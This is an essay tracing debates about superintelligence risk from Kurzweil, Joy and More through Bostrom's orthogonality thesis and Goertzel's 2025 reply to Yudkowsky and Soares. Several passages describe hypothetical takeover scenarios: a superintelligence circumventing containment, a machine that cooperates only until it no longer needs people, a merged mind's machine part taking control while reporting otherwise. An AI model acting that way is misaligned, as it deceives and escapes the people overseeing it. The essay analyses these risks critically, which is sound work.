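Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers took three years to double in speed in the early 1900s, two years by the 1950s, and one year by the late 1990s. He attributed this to what he called the law of accelerating returns, in which people use each generation of technology to build the next and spend more on a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he compared the process to lily pads spreading over a lake. The lake's owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday, but the lily pads double seven more times, growing 128-fold, and kill his fish.

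| Date | Forecast | Book |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A $1,000 computer performs about a trillion calculations a second | 1999 |
| 2019 | A $1,000 computer roughly matches one human brain | 1999 |
| 2029 | $1,000 of computing matches about 1,000 brains, and implants to improve memory and reasoning are coming into use | 1999 |
| By 2029 | A machine passes the Turing test by conversing as well as a human | 2005 |
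| Early 2030s | A year's new computers roughly match all living human brains | 2005 |
| 2045 | A year's new computers have a billion times the power of all human brains | 2005 |
| 2099 | No clear distinction remains between humans and computers | 1999 |

Kurzweil took 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He estimated that a simulation of one brain's functions needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people have 10²⁶ between them. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on it. A year's new machines would then perform

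(10¹² / 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second,

which is a billion times the human total. Unlike Vinge's Singularity, Kurzweil's begins only when there is an enormous amount of machine intelligence, roughly sixteen years after he expected the first machine to pass for human.

Kurzweil's dates don't fit a steady trend. He predicted that $1,000 would buy only 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, that figure would have to double about 30 times in about 13 years, or once every five months. He expected growth to speed up, but at one doubling a year the billionfold ratio would not arrive until the 2060s.

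Kirkus Reviews objected that the projection in Kurzweil's 1999 book required faith in technical breakthroughs nobody could yet foresee. Kurzweil partly answered this in his 2005 book, where he calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for improvement, but that doesn't show that engineers will achieve it on schedule.

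Kurzweil thought machines would need new software as well as faster hardware, and he expected much of that software to come from the brain. He predicted that in the 2020s, billions of microscopic robots would travel through a living person's capillaries and record how the neurons worked. Scientists would model the brain one region at a time, as Lloyd Watts had already done for much of the auditory system with a program that could locate and identify sounds. The same scans would make uploading possible. In *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil predicted that people would be able to scan and re-create a brain by 2029 and that this would be routine by 2040.

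Others doubted that people could do this, or do it safely. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. Kurzweil replied that people build models out of smaller models, and use computers to handle what they can't keep in their heads. W. French Anderson compared those who tinker with human biology to a boy who can take a watch apart and reassemble it, but will probably harm it if he tries to improve it. Kurzweil answered that tens of thousands of scientists would test each model carefully before going further. This is a good reply about models, since researchers can compare a simulated auditory region with a real one, but they would have nothing to compare with a person who had become a million times more intelligent.

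### "It will be us"

Kurzweil's argument about benevolence is scattered through his 2005 book, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers will learn how the brain works and build machines on the same principles, including those behind emotion and moral judgement.
2. People will put these machines into their bodies and brains, first to treat illness and later to become more intelligent.
3. Eventually nobody will be able to draw a line between people and machines.
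4. Advanced AI will therefore reflect our values, "because it will be us".

If all superintelligence came about through humans merging with machines, there would be no separate beings whose kindness was in doubt. Nobody asks whether a woman with a hearing implant will be kind to the person she was before the operation. This argument offers more reassurance than Moravec's idea of machines as mind children, since children can neglect their parents.

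However, Kurzweil used "us" in several ways. A machine might count as human because it is part of a living person, or because engineers copied its design from human brains. He also counted any machine intelligence "derived from our human civilization as still human", which would make Bostrom's paperclip machine human too. Whether a machine would be kind to a person stops being a question only if the machine is part of that person. A mind that merely resembles ours may still be dangerous to us, as other people often are. Both sides in the Cuban missile crisis had human brains and human values, yet Kurzweil reported that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war at between 33% and 50%.

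Engineers might also fail to copy human moral feeling. Kurzweil described spindle cells, large neurons involved in strong emotions and moral judgement. A human brain has only about 80,000 of them, but they connect to so many other regions that he thought it would be difficult to work out exactly how the cells operate until scientists had better models of those regions. Moral feeling would therefore be among the last things scientists understood, and a company with good models of vision, language and planning could sell a very capable machine before then.

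Kurzweil expected the machines to be "even more humanlike than humans today", because they would show the finer qualities of human thought far more often. His examples of these qualities, Einstein discovering general relativity and Beethoven composing symphonies he would never hear, are evidence of genius but not of kindness.

### A person as a pattern

The merger can protect people only if they survive it. Kurzweil held that a person is a pattern of information, a view he called patternism. He pointed out that the body constantly replaces its material. The protein filaments that help give a neuron its structure have a half-life of about ten minutes, and even long-lived neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every moment.

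If the pattern is what matters, it should be possible to continue it in a computer. But Kurzweil imagined somebody scanning him in his sleep, building a perfect copy, and telling him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed. "I may beg to differ," he wrote. The copy would remember being Ray Kurzweil, but from then on the two would have different experiences. He concluded that the copy was somebody else, and that destroying the original would kill him.

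Replacing Kurzweil's brain a little at a time, as in the operation Moravec had imagined, seems safer because he does not seem to die at any stage. Yet the result is the same as if somebody had copied him and destroyed the original, so he suspected that gradual replacement might kill him too. By the same reasoning, since the body replaces its own parts all the time, people would constantly be dying and being succeeded by others who resemble them. Kurzweil did not solve this problem, but wrote that "despite these dilemmas" he remained a patternist.

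One can accept much of this and still doubt that it helps with benevolence. Kurzweil says the pattern persists because it changes "slowly and in a continuum", but growth in machine intelligence from rough parity with humans to a billion times as much in about thirteen years is not slow. A person can also remain the same person while their values change completely, as when a gentle student becomes a cruel dictator, so continuity of identity does not ensure benevolence.

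Merging with machines also raised the question of whether the electronic parts would feel anything. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained about "cybernetic totalists" who treat subjective experience as unreal or unimportant. Kurzweil agreed with him that experience was essential to ethics, and conceded that no instrument could detect it without relying on philosophical assumptions. He predicted that people would still believe machines that claimed to be conscious, because the machines would be intelligent and persuasive, make people laugh and cry, and get angry with anyone who disagreed. He acknowledged that this was a prediction about politics and psychology. If people wrongly accepted these claims, gradual replacement would lead to the society of unconscious machines that Good had considered pointless.

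### One part in a billion

Suppose the merger goes ahead and people survive it. Kurzweil's own figures show how small the biological part of each mind would be. If ten billion people shared the new computers of 2045 equally, each would receive

10³⁵ / 10¹⁰ = 10²⁵ calculations per second,

compared with 10¹⁶ for the brain itself. The brain would contribute one part in a billion, like one second in 32 years. With a doubling every year, it would contribute one part in a trillion ten years later.

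A small part can still control a large system, as a rudder steers a ship. Moravec had imagined huge robot companies whose simple modules set their goals, and Kurzweil's spindle cells seem to affect whom we love and what we find wrong, though they make up less than a millionth of the brain's hundred billion or so neurons. But a rudder steers because somebody designed the ship to respond to it. Somebody would likewise have to design the machine part of a merged mind to take its goals from the biological part, and to keep doing so as it grew. People who merged with machines would therefore face the problem of Friendly AI within their own minds.

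The difference in speed makes this harder. Kurzweil estimated that electronics are at least a million times faster than signalling between neurons. In the second that the biological part of a person spends considering a plan, the machine part can do work that would take a human more than eleven days. Steve Witham's 1993 warning about the owners of clever slaves would then apply within a single person.

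A merged person whose machine part had taken over might sincerely report that she was still in charge. Kurzweil described experiments by Benjamin Libet in which brain activity that led to an action began about a third of a second before the conscious decision to act. He also described patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate. When one hemisphere starts an action, the other invents a reason for it.

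A patternist could reply that it doesn't matter whether the biological or the machine part is in control, because both are equally the person. That may be right, but then the person's original values have no special authority over what that person becomes. Kurzweil expected a "postbiological era" to follow the merger eventually, and wrote only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential".

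### People who decline

Some people would refuse to merge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecasts that in 2099 humans without implants will be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. People without implants would presumably have little say in politics either.

By 2005 Kurzweil was more reassuring. He thought the superhuman intelligences would seem to unenhanced people like devoted servants, and that serving them would take only a trivial portion of the new intelligence. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a woman called Molly worries that somebody will want to turn her matter into a billion faster minds. The character Ray tells her that the whole biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so keeping it would use almost none of those resources. When he compares this to our efforts to preserve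 the rain forest, Molly says that is what she was afraid of.

Molly is right to worry. Being kind would take few of the merged humans' resources, but Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire who doesn't send you $77 shows that this doesn't guarantee kindness. Kurzweil also argued that merged humans would value their biological heritage, but people value the rain forest and still cut it down when they want the land for something else.

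In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) challenged the claim that AI would be us by asking, "But which of us?" His answer was the rich and powerful first, and others later if the powerful allowed it. He expected unregulated AI to extend military and economic competition until humans differed more from one another in intelligence than people differ from their pets. People would keep their competitive instincts and would respect one another according to intelligence. He thought the public should learn about this prospect and decide whether they wanted it.

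This objection is especially serious for Kurzweil because it applies even if the technology works. A perfect implant would give its owner more power to act on ambition and jealousy, as on any other motive. Merging protects the people who merge, but it could leave everyone else more dependent on others' goodwill than they are now.

### If separate machines come first

Kurzweil's argument also works only if the merger keeps up with AI, but his own figures suggest that separate machines would come first. He estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, while uploading a particular person takes 10¹⁹, because the computer has to represent the important details of that person's hundred billion neurons and hundred trillion connections. Closing that thousandfold gap takes ten annual doublings, so he expected affordable hardware for uploading about a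 decade after affordable hardware for human-level AI. He also wrote that once AI reached the human level it would "necessarily soar past it".

People could start merging earlier by using implants. Kurzweil pointed to devices that already restored hearing or treated Parkinson's disease, and to monkeys at Duke University that moved a robot by thought alone. None of these made anybody more intelligent. Improving a brain is also harder than improving a computer, because an engineer can't switch it off to replace a part and has to avoid injuring the patient. Kurzweil complained, too, that new health technologies in the United States waited five to ten years for approval.

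Kurzweil expected AI to emerge from many different projects and to become "deeply integrated into our civilization's infrastructure". This integration would probably come quickly, but it is different from a merger, because a program that runs the power grid can be part of our civilization, and we can depend on it, without it sharing our wishes.

If a separate superintelligence arrived first, implants might make people easier to control. Kurzweil warned that governments, extremists or a clever individual could put invisible robots into food or water to monitor people's thoughts and influence or control them. Attackers might also hack the robots that people had chosen to have implanted. He was thinking of human attackers, but a hostile AI could use the same methods, probably more effectively.

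### "No absolute protection"

Kurzweil worried about AI more than his talk of merging suggests. He called unfriendly AI an even more compelling existential risk than runaway nanotechnology, and asked who could say that more intelligent robots would remain reliably friendly to "mere biological humans". He discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI briefly and with respect, quoting his warning that people had to get a self-improving AI right the first time because nobody could recall it. But he thought such proposals were only "useful for discussion", and that no strategy devised in 2005 could guarantee that future AI would have human ethics and values.

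Kurzweil's doubts about technical safeguards came from comparing AI with nanotechnology. One proposed safeguard for self-copying machines, the broadcast architecture, required each machine to get its instructions from a secure central computer before it could copy itself. Kurzweil thought this could prevent accidents because the machines would be too stupid to get around it. But he argued that it would not contain a superintelligence, because greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent measures" designed by a lesser one.

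Hibbard replied that a greater intelligence would not circumvent the measures if people designed it not to want to. He was right that Kurzweil had confused restraining a mind with choosing its aims. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had based their plans on that distinction. But nobody knew how to give a machine the right aims, so Kurzweil was right that there was no guarantee, even though his argument about intelligence did not establish it.

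Kurzweil expected no technical solution, so he relied on society. He recommended an open free market in which AI advanced in small steps and customers could reject each one. He also wanted people to foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity, so that AI developed in their society would reflect these values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote, adding that the strategy was not foolproof.

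Markets work by trial and error. Customers are good at rejecting products whose faults they can see and whose damage they can survive, but Kurzweil wrote in the same chapter that people "cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks. He took some comfort from the history of computer viruses, which a largely unregulated industry had kept to a nuisance. However, the programmers who fought those viruses were far more intelligent than the viruses, whereas people would be less intelligent than a superintelligence.

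Hibbard also attacked Kurzweil's preference for open markets over secret government programmes. He pointed out that people build and control nuclear weapons too, so one could equally say that those weapons reflect our values and need no regulation. He noted that in October 2005 Kurzweil and Bill Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil could answer that secret programmes would drive AI research underground, where he thought dangerous uses would be more likely to dominate, but governments can regulate openly. Hibbard wanted them to do so, and to develop law-abiding AIs that would help find and eliminate the others. This resembled Kurzweil's plan to invest in defences against engineered viruses and nanotechnology.

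Joy recommended the book in its opening pages as a call for further dialogue, while noting that he and Kurzweil disagreed about the balance of promise and peril.

### The same answer in 2024

Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. The publisher again credits him with predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the merging of human and artificial intelligence. The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, describes him as even more confident about the Singularity than he was in 2005. Daniel S. Smith, reviewing the book on a Times of Israel blog, reports that Kurzweil argues AI will be an extension of ourselves and not a competitor. Kurzweil expects links between brains and computers to let us explore, in seconds or minutes, ideas that people today can't imagine.

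Kurzweil had therefore kept his answer that humans and machines would merge, although one of its difficulties had become easier to see. By 2024 millions of people were using AI that had learned mainly from text, not from scanned brains, while the few people with brain implants had them to treat an illness or disability.

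## 2000–2005: The call for relinquishment and the proactionary reply

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would turn into robots, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy concluded that intelligent robots were possible and that Kurzweil had understated the danger. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for relinquishment, by which he meant giving up research on the most dangerous technologies.

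### What frightened Bill Joy

Kurzweil's book quotes a passage on how people might lose control without any machine seizing it. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would be suicide. If a small elite stayed in control instead, it would have no use for everybody else. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

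Joy found support in Moravec's *Robot*, which compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot companies would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He again proposed taxes and laws to delay this, but Joy called the picture "a textbook dystopia". Joy also rejected the idea that people could survive by moving their minds into machines, and wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

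Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a nanomachine or a robot might copy itself. Suppose that a nanomachine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and copies itself every hour. After 100 hours, or just over four days, there would be

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them,

weighing about as much as all life on Earth without its water. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, whereas Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough for the new technologies, so that a small group or one person could cause a catastrophe.

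Copying is a weaker reason to fear a superintelligence than to fear a germ, because the danger from a superintelligence depends more on its goals. A single machine with the wrong goal might kill everyone without copying itself, while a million copies of a machine designed to help people would be welcome. Joy did not discuss where a machine's goals would come from, though his experience as a programmer is more relevant to that question than his argument about copying. He had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and thought people overestimated their ability to design things.

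Joy considered defensive shields, such as Drexler's proposed immune system against runaway nanomachines, but thought that such a shield might itself attack the biosphere. He proposed instead to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", though he did not list which kinds. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted similar inspections on a much larger scale, both online and in laboratories. He also wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and have the courage to report violations. He admitted that companies would resent the loss of secrecy.

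His precedent has had mixed results. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But most countries have never built such weapons, so the treaty may have reduced the danger without ending it.

### Three objections to a ban

The first reactions on the Extropians list came on 14 March 2000. More (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, quoted a subscriber who found the article "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was surprised only by its author. Clements (2000), writing under the same title, expected the article to be "a watershed event".

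More replied at length in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He scolded Joy for not having studied earlier work on the subject, but made careless errors himself. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set off Joy's fears, but the conversation was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also wrote that Joy never discussed merging with machines, though Joy had discussed the idea and rejected it.

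More's first argument was that a ban could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised such large medical and military benefits, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. Vinge had said much the same about AI in 1993. This is a strong objection to expecting a perfect ban, but an imperfect one might still slow the research. Its value would then depend on what people did with the extra time.

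He also argued that a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to the hateful and authoritarian. Kurzweil (2000) agreed in *Promise and Peril* that broad bans would drive research underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on it. Both wanted open societies to stay ahead and work on defences. This is sensible for germs, because a laboratory that studies a virus first may have a vaccine ready when somebody releases it. But a responsible team that builds a superintelligence first protects people only if it knows how to give the machine the right goals. If nobody knows how, the team's machine may be as dangerous as one built by terrorists.

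More's remaining argument was that delay kills. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and accused Joy of prolonging it. The size of this cost is easy to estimate. Suppose, generously to More, that the new technologies would end all deaths as soon as they arrived. A year's delay would then cost about 55 million lives, and extinction would cost six billion. Counting only people already alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

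55 million / 6 billion ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

More's argument is therefore sound against a delay that makes the technologies hardly any safer. It is much stronger against giving them up for good, since everyone now alive would then die anyway, mostly of diseases that the technologies might have cured. More added that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. He was entitled to that view, but people who disagreed would face the same risk from the technologies.

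More's position did not require him to believe that AI would be kind. He granted that people had to keep working on the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI" and wanted more thought about how to limit it. His main suggestion was to absorb the new machines into human bodies and organisations as quickly as possible, so that they became "part of us", which was also Kurzweil's answer.

Kurzweil was closer to Joy than More was. He often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible, and said that he and Joy disagreed about how narrowly to define what people should give up. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers might, for example, give up nanomachines that could copy themselves in the wild but carry on with the rest of nanotechnology. His examples did not include AI, where it is harder to see what to give up. One candidate might be programs that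 improve themselves without supervision, but a regulator enforcing a ban would have to recognise such a program before it had improved very much.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

On 26 May 2003, Hibbard told the SL4 list that there were three broad policies towards AI: prohibit it, as Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, as he said the Singularity Institute and most list members wanted; or allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely. But he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, because he expected rich and powerful institutions to sacrifice safety for selfish reasons, sometimes only mildly selfish ones.

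Hibbard expected the first truly intelligent machines to be decades away, and the Singularity to follow years or decades later. He reasoned that machines could not think intelligently about horses until they had connected the word with the sight, sound and smell of horses, and that they would then need a lot of experience to develop good judgement. He therefore thought regulation could wait for a breakthrough, after which a public raised on films about dangerous robots would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power.

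He answered the list's objections. Some thought officials were too stupid to understand AI designs. He pointed out that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince regulators that their machines were safe. Others feared that rules would slow down only the honest. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could spend enormous sums on safe AI. The American defence budget alone was then about $400 billion a year. He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem", and could only hope that democracies would cooperate and develop safe AI first.

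Hibbard's reply about outlaws holds as long as a dangerous AI needs a great deal of equipment. His plan also depends on slow progress, as he knew. Goertzel, whose message he was answering, expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which would leave regulators much less time. Regulators would also need a reliable test of safety. Hibbard wanted them to check that a machine's rewards served human happiness, but if Yudkowsky was right about machines that manufacture smiles, they might approve a design that would kill everyone.

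### The proactionary principle

More next answered the advocates of caution with a general rule for decisions about technology, the proactionary principle. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), a notice on a website about extending healthy life, the idea took shape that February at the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit. Kurzweil was a keynote participant, and Minsky supported the meeting. The rule was aimed against the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. The Wingspread Declaration's version calls for precautions against a threat to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

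More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, argued that this rule assumes the worst about new technologies and ignores both their benefits and the harm that restrictions do. Applied in the past, he thought, it would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. His first draft had seven rules. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the version of 29 July, announces nine but lists ten. In November, More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, asked for comments on an "almost-final" version:

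| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Guard the freedom to innovate | People who want a restriction must prove that it is justified |
| Use objective methods | Make forecasts openly and let disinterested experts and critics test them |
| Be comprehensive | Consider all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities |
| Be open | Consider everyone the decision may affect |
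| Simplify | Use no more complicated a method than necessary |
| Prioritize and triage | Put immediate threats before distant ones and proven threats before hypothetical ones; favour the measure with the highest expected value |
| Apply measures proportionally | Restrict an activity only if the harm is both probable and severe enough, and only as much as it warrants |
| Respect tradeoffs | Where feasible, let people weigh their own values |
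| Treat symmetrically | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard |
| Renew and refresh | Arrange to reconsider the decision later |

Most of these would improve any policy. More had moved some way from dynamic optimism, his old habit of looking for opportunities in every difficulty, towards a procedure that also involved weighing downsides. He did not reject regulators altogether, and wrote in a journal article that agencies, "if involved", should apply the proactionary principle.

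The burden of proof makes the greatest difference. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would bring a gain B, that a failed one would bring a loss L, and that p is the probability of failure. Building it is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B / (B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, the risk p must be below 1%. If careful experts give estimates from 0.1% to 20%, neither the builders nor their critics can prove whether the risk is below or above 1%. The builders must then stop under the precautionary principle, but may go ahead under More's first rule. Hibbard was on the precautionary side because he required designers to prove their machines safe, although he did not want a ban.

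### When the first failure may be final

More wrote that being proactive means "learning by acting", and that people should handle a technology's bad effects through compensation and repair. This works for a new pesticide. If it poisons the bees in one valley, farmers notice, the maker pays damages, and regulators change the rules. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the mistake or to pay or receive compensation. Joy had cited David Forrest's related observation that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so legal liability could not deal with that risk. More nevertheless praised the common law's reliance on liability as more balanced than precaution.

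Several of More's priorities also count against acting early. He ranked hypothetical and distant threats below proven and immediate ones, and in 2005 superintelligence was both hypothetical and distant. His triage rule would have favored spending on malaria instead. That may have been reasonable in 2005, but if a threat kills without warning, it remains hypothetical until it is too late to prevent the deaths.

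More has a good answer in the same rules. He gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, though this came last on his list. The rule on proportion lets people discount a harm if they could adapt to it, so extinction gets no discount. He also preferred whichever measure had the highest expected value. On the earlier figures, a one-year moratorium that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points would save 120 million lives on average and lose 55 million. The final rule would also supply a date for reviewing the moratorium. Read this way, the proactionary principle could support strict limits on superintelligence.

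Somebody must first prove, however, that the probability is significant, and there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate it. The best evidence would come from weaker machines, but these might behave well only because they were weak. The first rule can therefore prevent people from ever applying the rule on proportion. More himself had less reason to worry about this, since he had told Vinge in 1998 that he expected a slow transition. If he was right, mistakes would be small and visible at first, and his principle would suit AI quite well, but its safety depends on that forecast, which isn't part of the principle.

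### Hugo de Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, agreed with Joy about the danger but kept working. Finney (1997) had told the Extropians about de Garis's ideas in August 1997, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. De Garis used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a godlike machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. He called those who wanted to build artilects Cosmists and those who opposed building them Terrans.

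In *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005, de Garis (2001) considered the argument that artilects would respect humans as their parents. He thought they might, but that nobody could be certain, because people kill mosquitoes without admiring their intricacy. He argued that the Terrans, who oppose building artilects, would therefore try to exterminate the Cosmists, who want to build them, before it was too late, and that the war would kill billions. Merging with machines would not prevent it. A grain of matter added to a baby's brain could outthink the rest of the brain by a factor of trillions, so Terrans would regard the child as an artilect in disguise.

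De Garis's forecast of the death toll is weak. A later conference paper with the same title, *The Artilect War*, extrapolates from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars to the late twenty-first century. He also took the roughly even votes at his lectures as a sign of how bitterly humanity would divide, but people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample, and a vote in favor of building such machines doesn't show that the voter would kill for them.

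Even so, de Garis wrote, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He wanted to warn people in time for them to stop the Cosmists if they chose, but thought it too early to end his own research while household robots and other useful products were decades away from becoming dangerous. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) judged the extinction of humanity a lesser tragedy than never building an artilect. He valued one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings, though the draft of his book says a trillion trillion. Even the lower figure would justify sacrificing all six billion people for one chance in a hundred trillion of creating an artilect.

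De Garis defended this by imagining a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger creatures. He thought it would have been a tragedy to lose Beethoven this way, even though larger creatures went on to eat countless bacteria. He expected artilects to create things as far beyond us as Beethoven's Ninth Symphony is beyond a bacterium. But an artilect might want only to make paperclips, in which case humanity would have died and even a Cosmist would find nothing to admire in the result.

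## 2006–2026: What became of these expectations

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. Twenty years later, many of the people who had argued on its mailing list were still arguing about superintelligence, and some wanted governments to stop anyone from building it.

### The orthogonality thesis

In December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence might recognise what is good and still not act on it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he turned this remark into a general principle, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible mind. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple machine couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid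 might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis implies that a machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that loves humanity are both possible, but it leaves open how likely a company is to build either one.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which let him avoid much of the dispute about whether moral beliefs can motivate anyone. David Hume thought that beliefs never move people to act without a desire, and if he was right, the thesis is easy to defend. Bostrom argued that it could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have desires strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or might never acquire the moral beliefs that would motivate it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who takes care to avoid pain but doesn't mind the prospect of it on a future Tuesday. The man would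 book his dentistry for Tuesdays and refuse to pay extra for an anaesthetic. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

A defender of the view that moral truths move everyone who fully understands them can accept all this. Bostrom replied that a superb planner might lack the faculty needed for full understanding. The defender can grant this and still hold that nearly all superintelligences would have the faculty, because a superintelligence exceeds us in nearly every field, and understanding morality may well be one of those fields. But he needs to argue that they would, since he can no longer assume that the faculty comes with skill at planning.

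People who cite the thesis as proof that superintelligence would be dangerous also need a further argument. Bostrom offered one in the same paper, arguing that almost any final goal would give a machine convergent subgoals, including keeping the same final goal and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky had discussed such subgoals in 2001. Bostrom's example was a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. If it has no other goal and checking has no downside, it never has a reason to stop.

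He also described a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which helps people for as long as this gets it more digits. If it later predicts that destroying them would produce more, its behaviour changes at once. A long record of cooperation would therefore be little evidence of what it would do when it no longer needed people.

### Goertzel's reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

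In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is slightly broader than their claim. According to the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, the claim concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

Goertzel, once the Institute's head of research, had criticised its "Scary Idea" in a 2010 post that Shapira lists. On 1 October, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he accepted that nobody could rule out extinction but denied that it was nearly certain. He accepted as probably true the argument that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people, but wrote that nobody would choose a mind that way. He wrote that people would create "mind children" that began with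 some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a lottery. But how far it helps depends on how strongly developers can influence the result. Suppose that only one possible mind in a billion is safe for humans, and that the developers' efforts multiply the odds of getting a safe one by k. The odds are then

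k × 10⁻⁹,

which gives about a 9% chance of a safe mind if k is 10⁸ and 91% if k is 10¹⁰. Goertzel is surely right that k is enormous, but he didn't show that it is large enough.

He also claimed that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had shown that intelligence and values are not orthogonal. In theory, he wrote, an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have arbitrarily stupid values, but in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and human compassion extends further than that of most other mammals. People can meaningfully influence how language models behave by training them.

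If training can make a model kinder, Goertzel has some reason for hope. But different training could have made the same model crueller, which supports the view that a machine's values come from how people make it. Mammals evolved to nurse their young, which is another explanation for the comparison with animals. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, and Goertzel granted that possibility, so they disagree less than Goertzel suggested.

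A reader pointed out beneath the article that the book does not call a beneficial superintelligence impossible. Goertzel does not want to build one with current techniques. He thinks language models lack the architecture for human-level intelligence, and is developing another system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be capable of deep reflection and moral agency. If Hyperon is different enough from current techniques, the book's claim does not cover it.

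John Clark, who had shared a mailing list with both men in the 1990s, endorsed Goertzel's reply the same day. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) added that Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could work on a programming project for 30 hours and also had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour. He called this a separate topic, though "perhaps not completely unrelated". If his figures are right, they are evidence against the view that every gain in ability makes a model behave worse. They do not show that capable machines are good by default, because Anthropic trains its models to behave well. They also do not show how a model would behave if nobody could correct it.

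Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics had told them that their work would destroy the world, complained that the book did not supply the evidence its title led them to expect. A review in The Guardian, which Currier (2025) reposted, cited Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". His record is a good reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't show that his arguments are wrong.

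### Would AIs need our courts?

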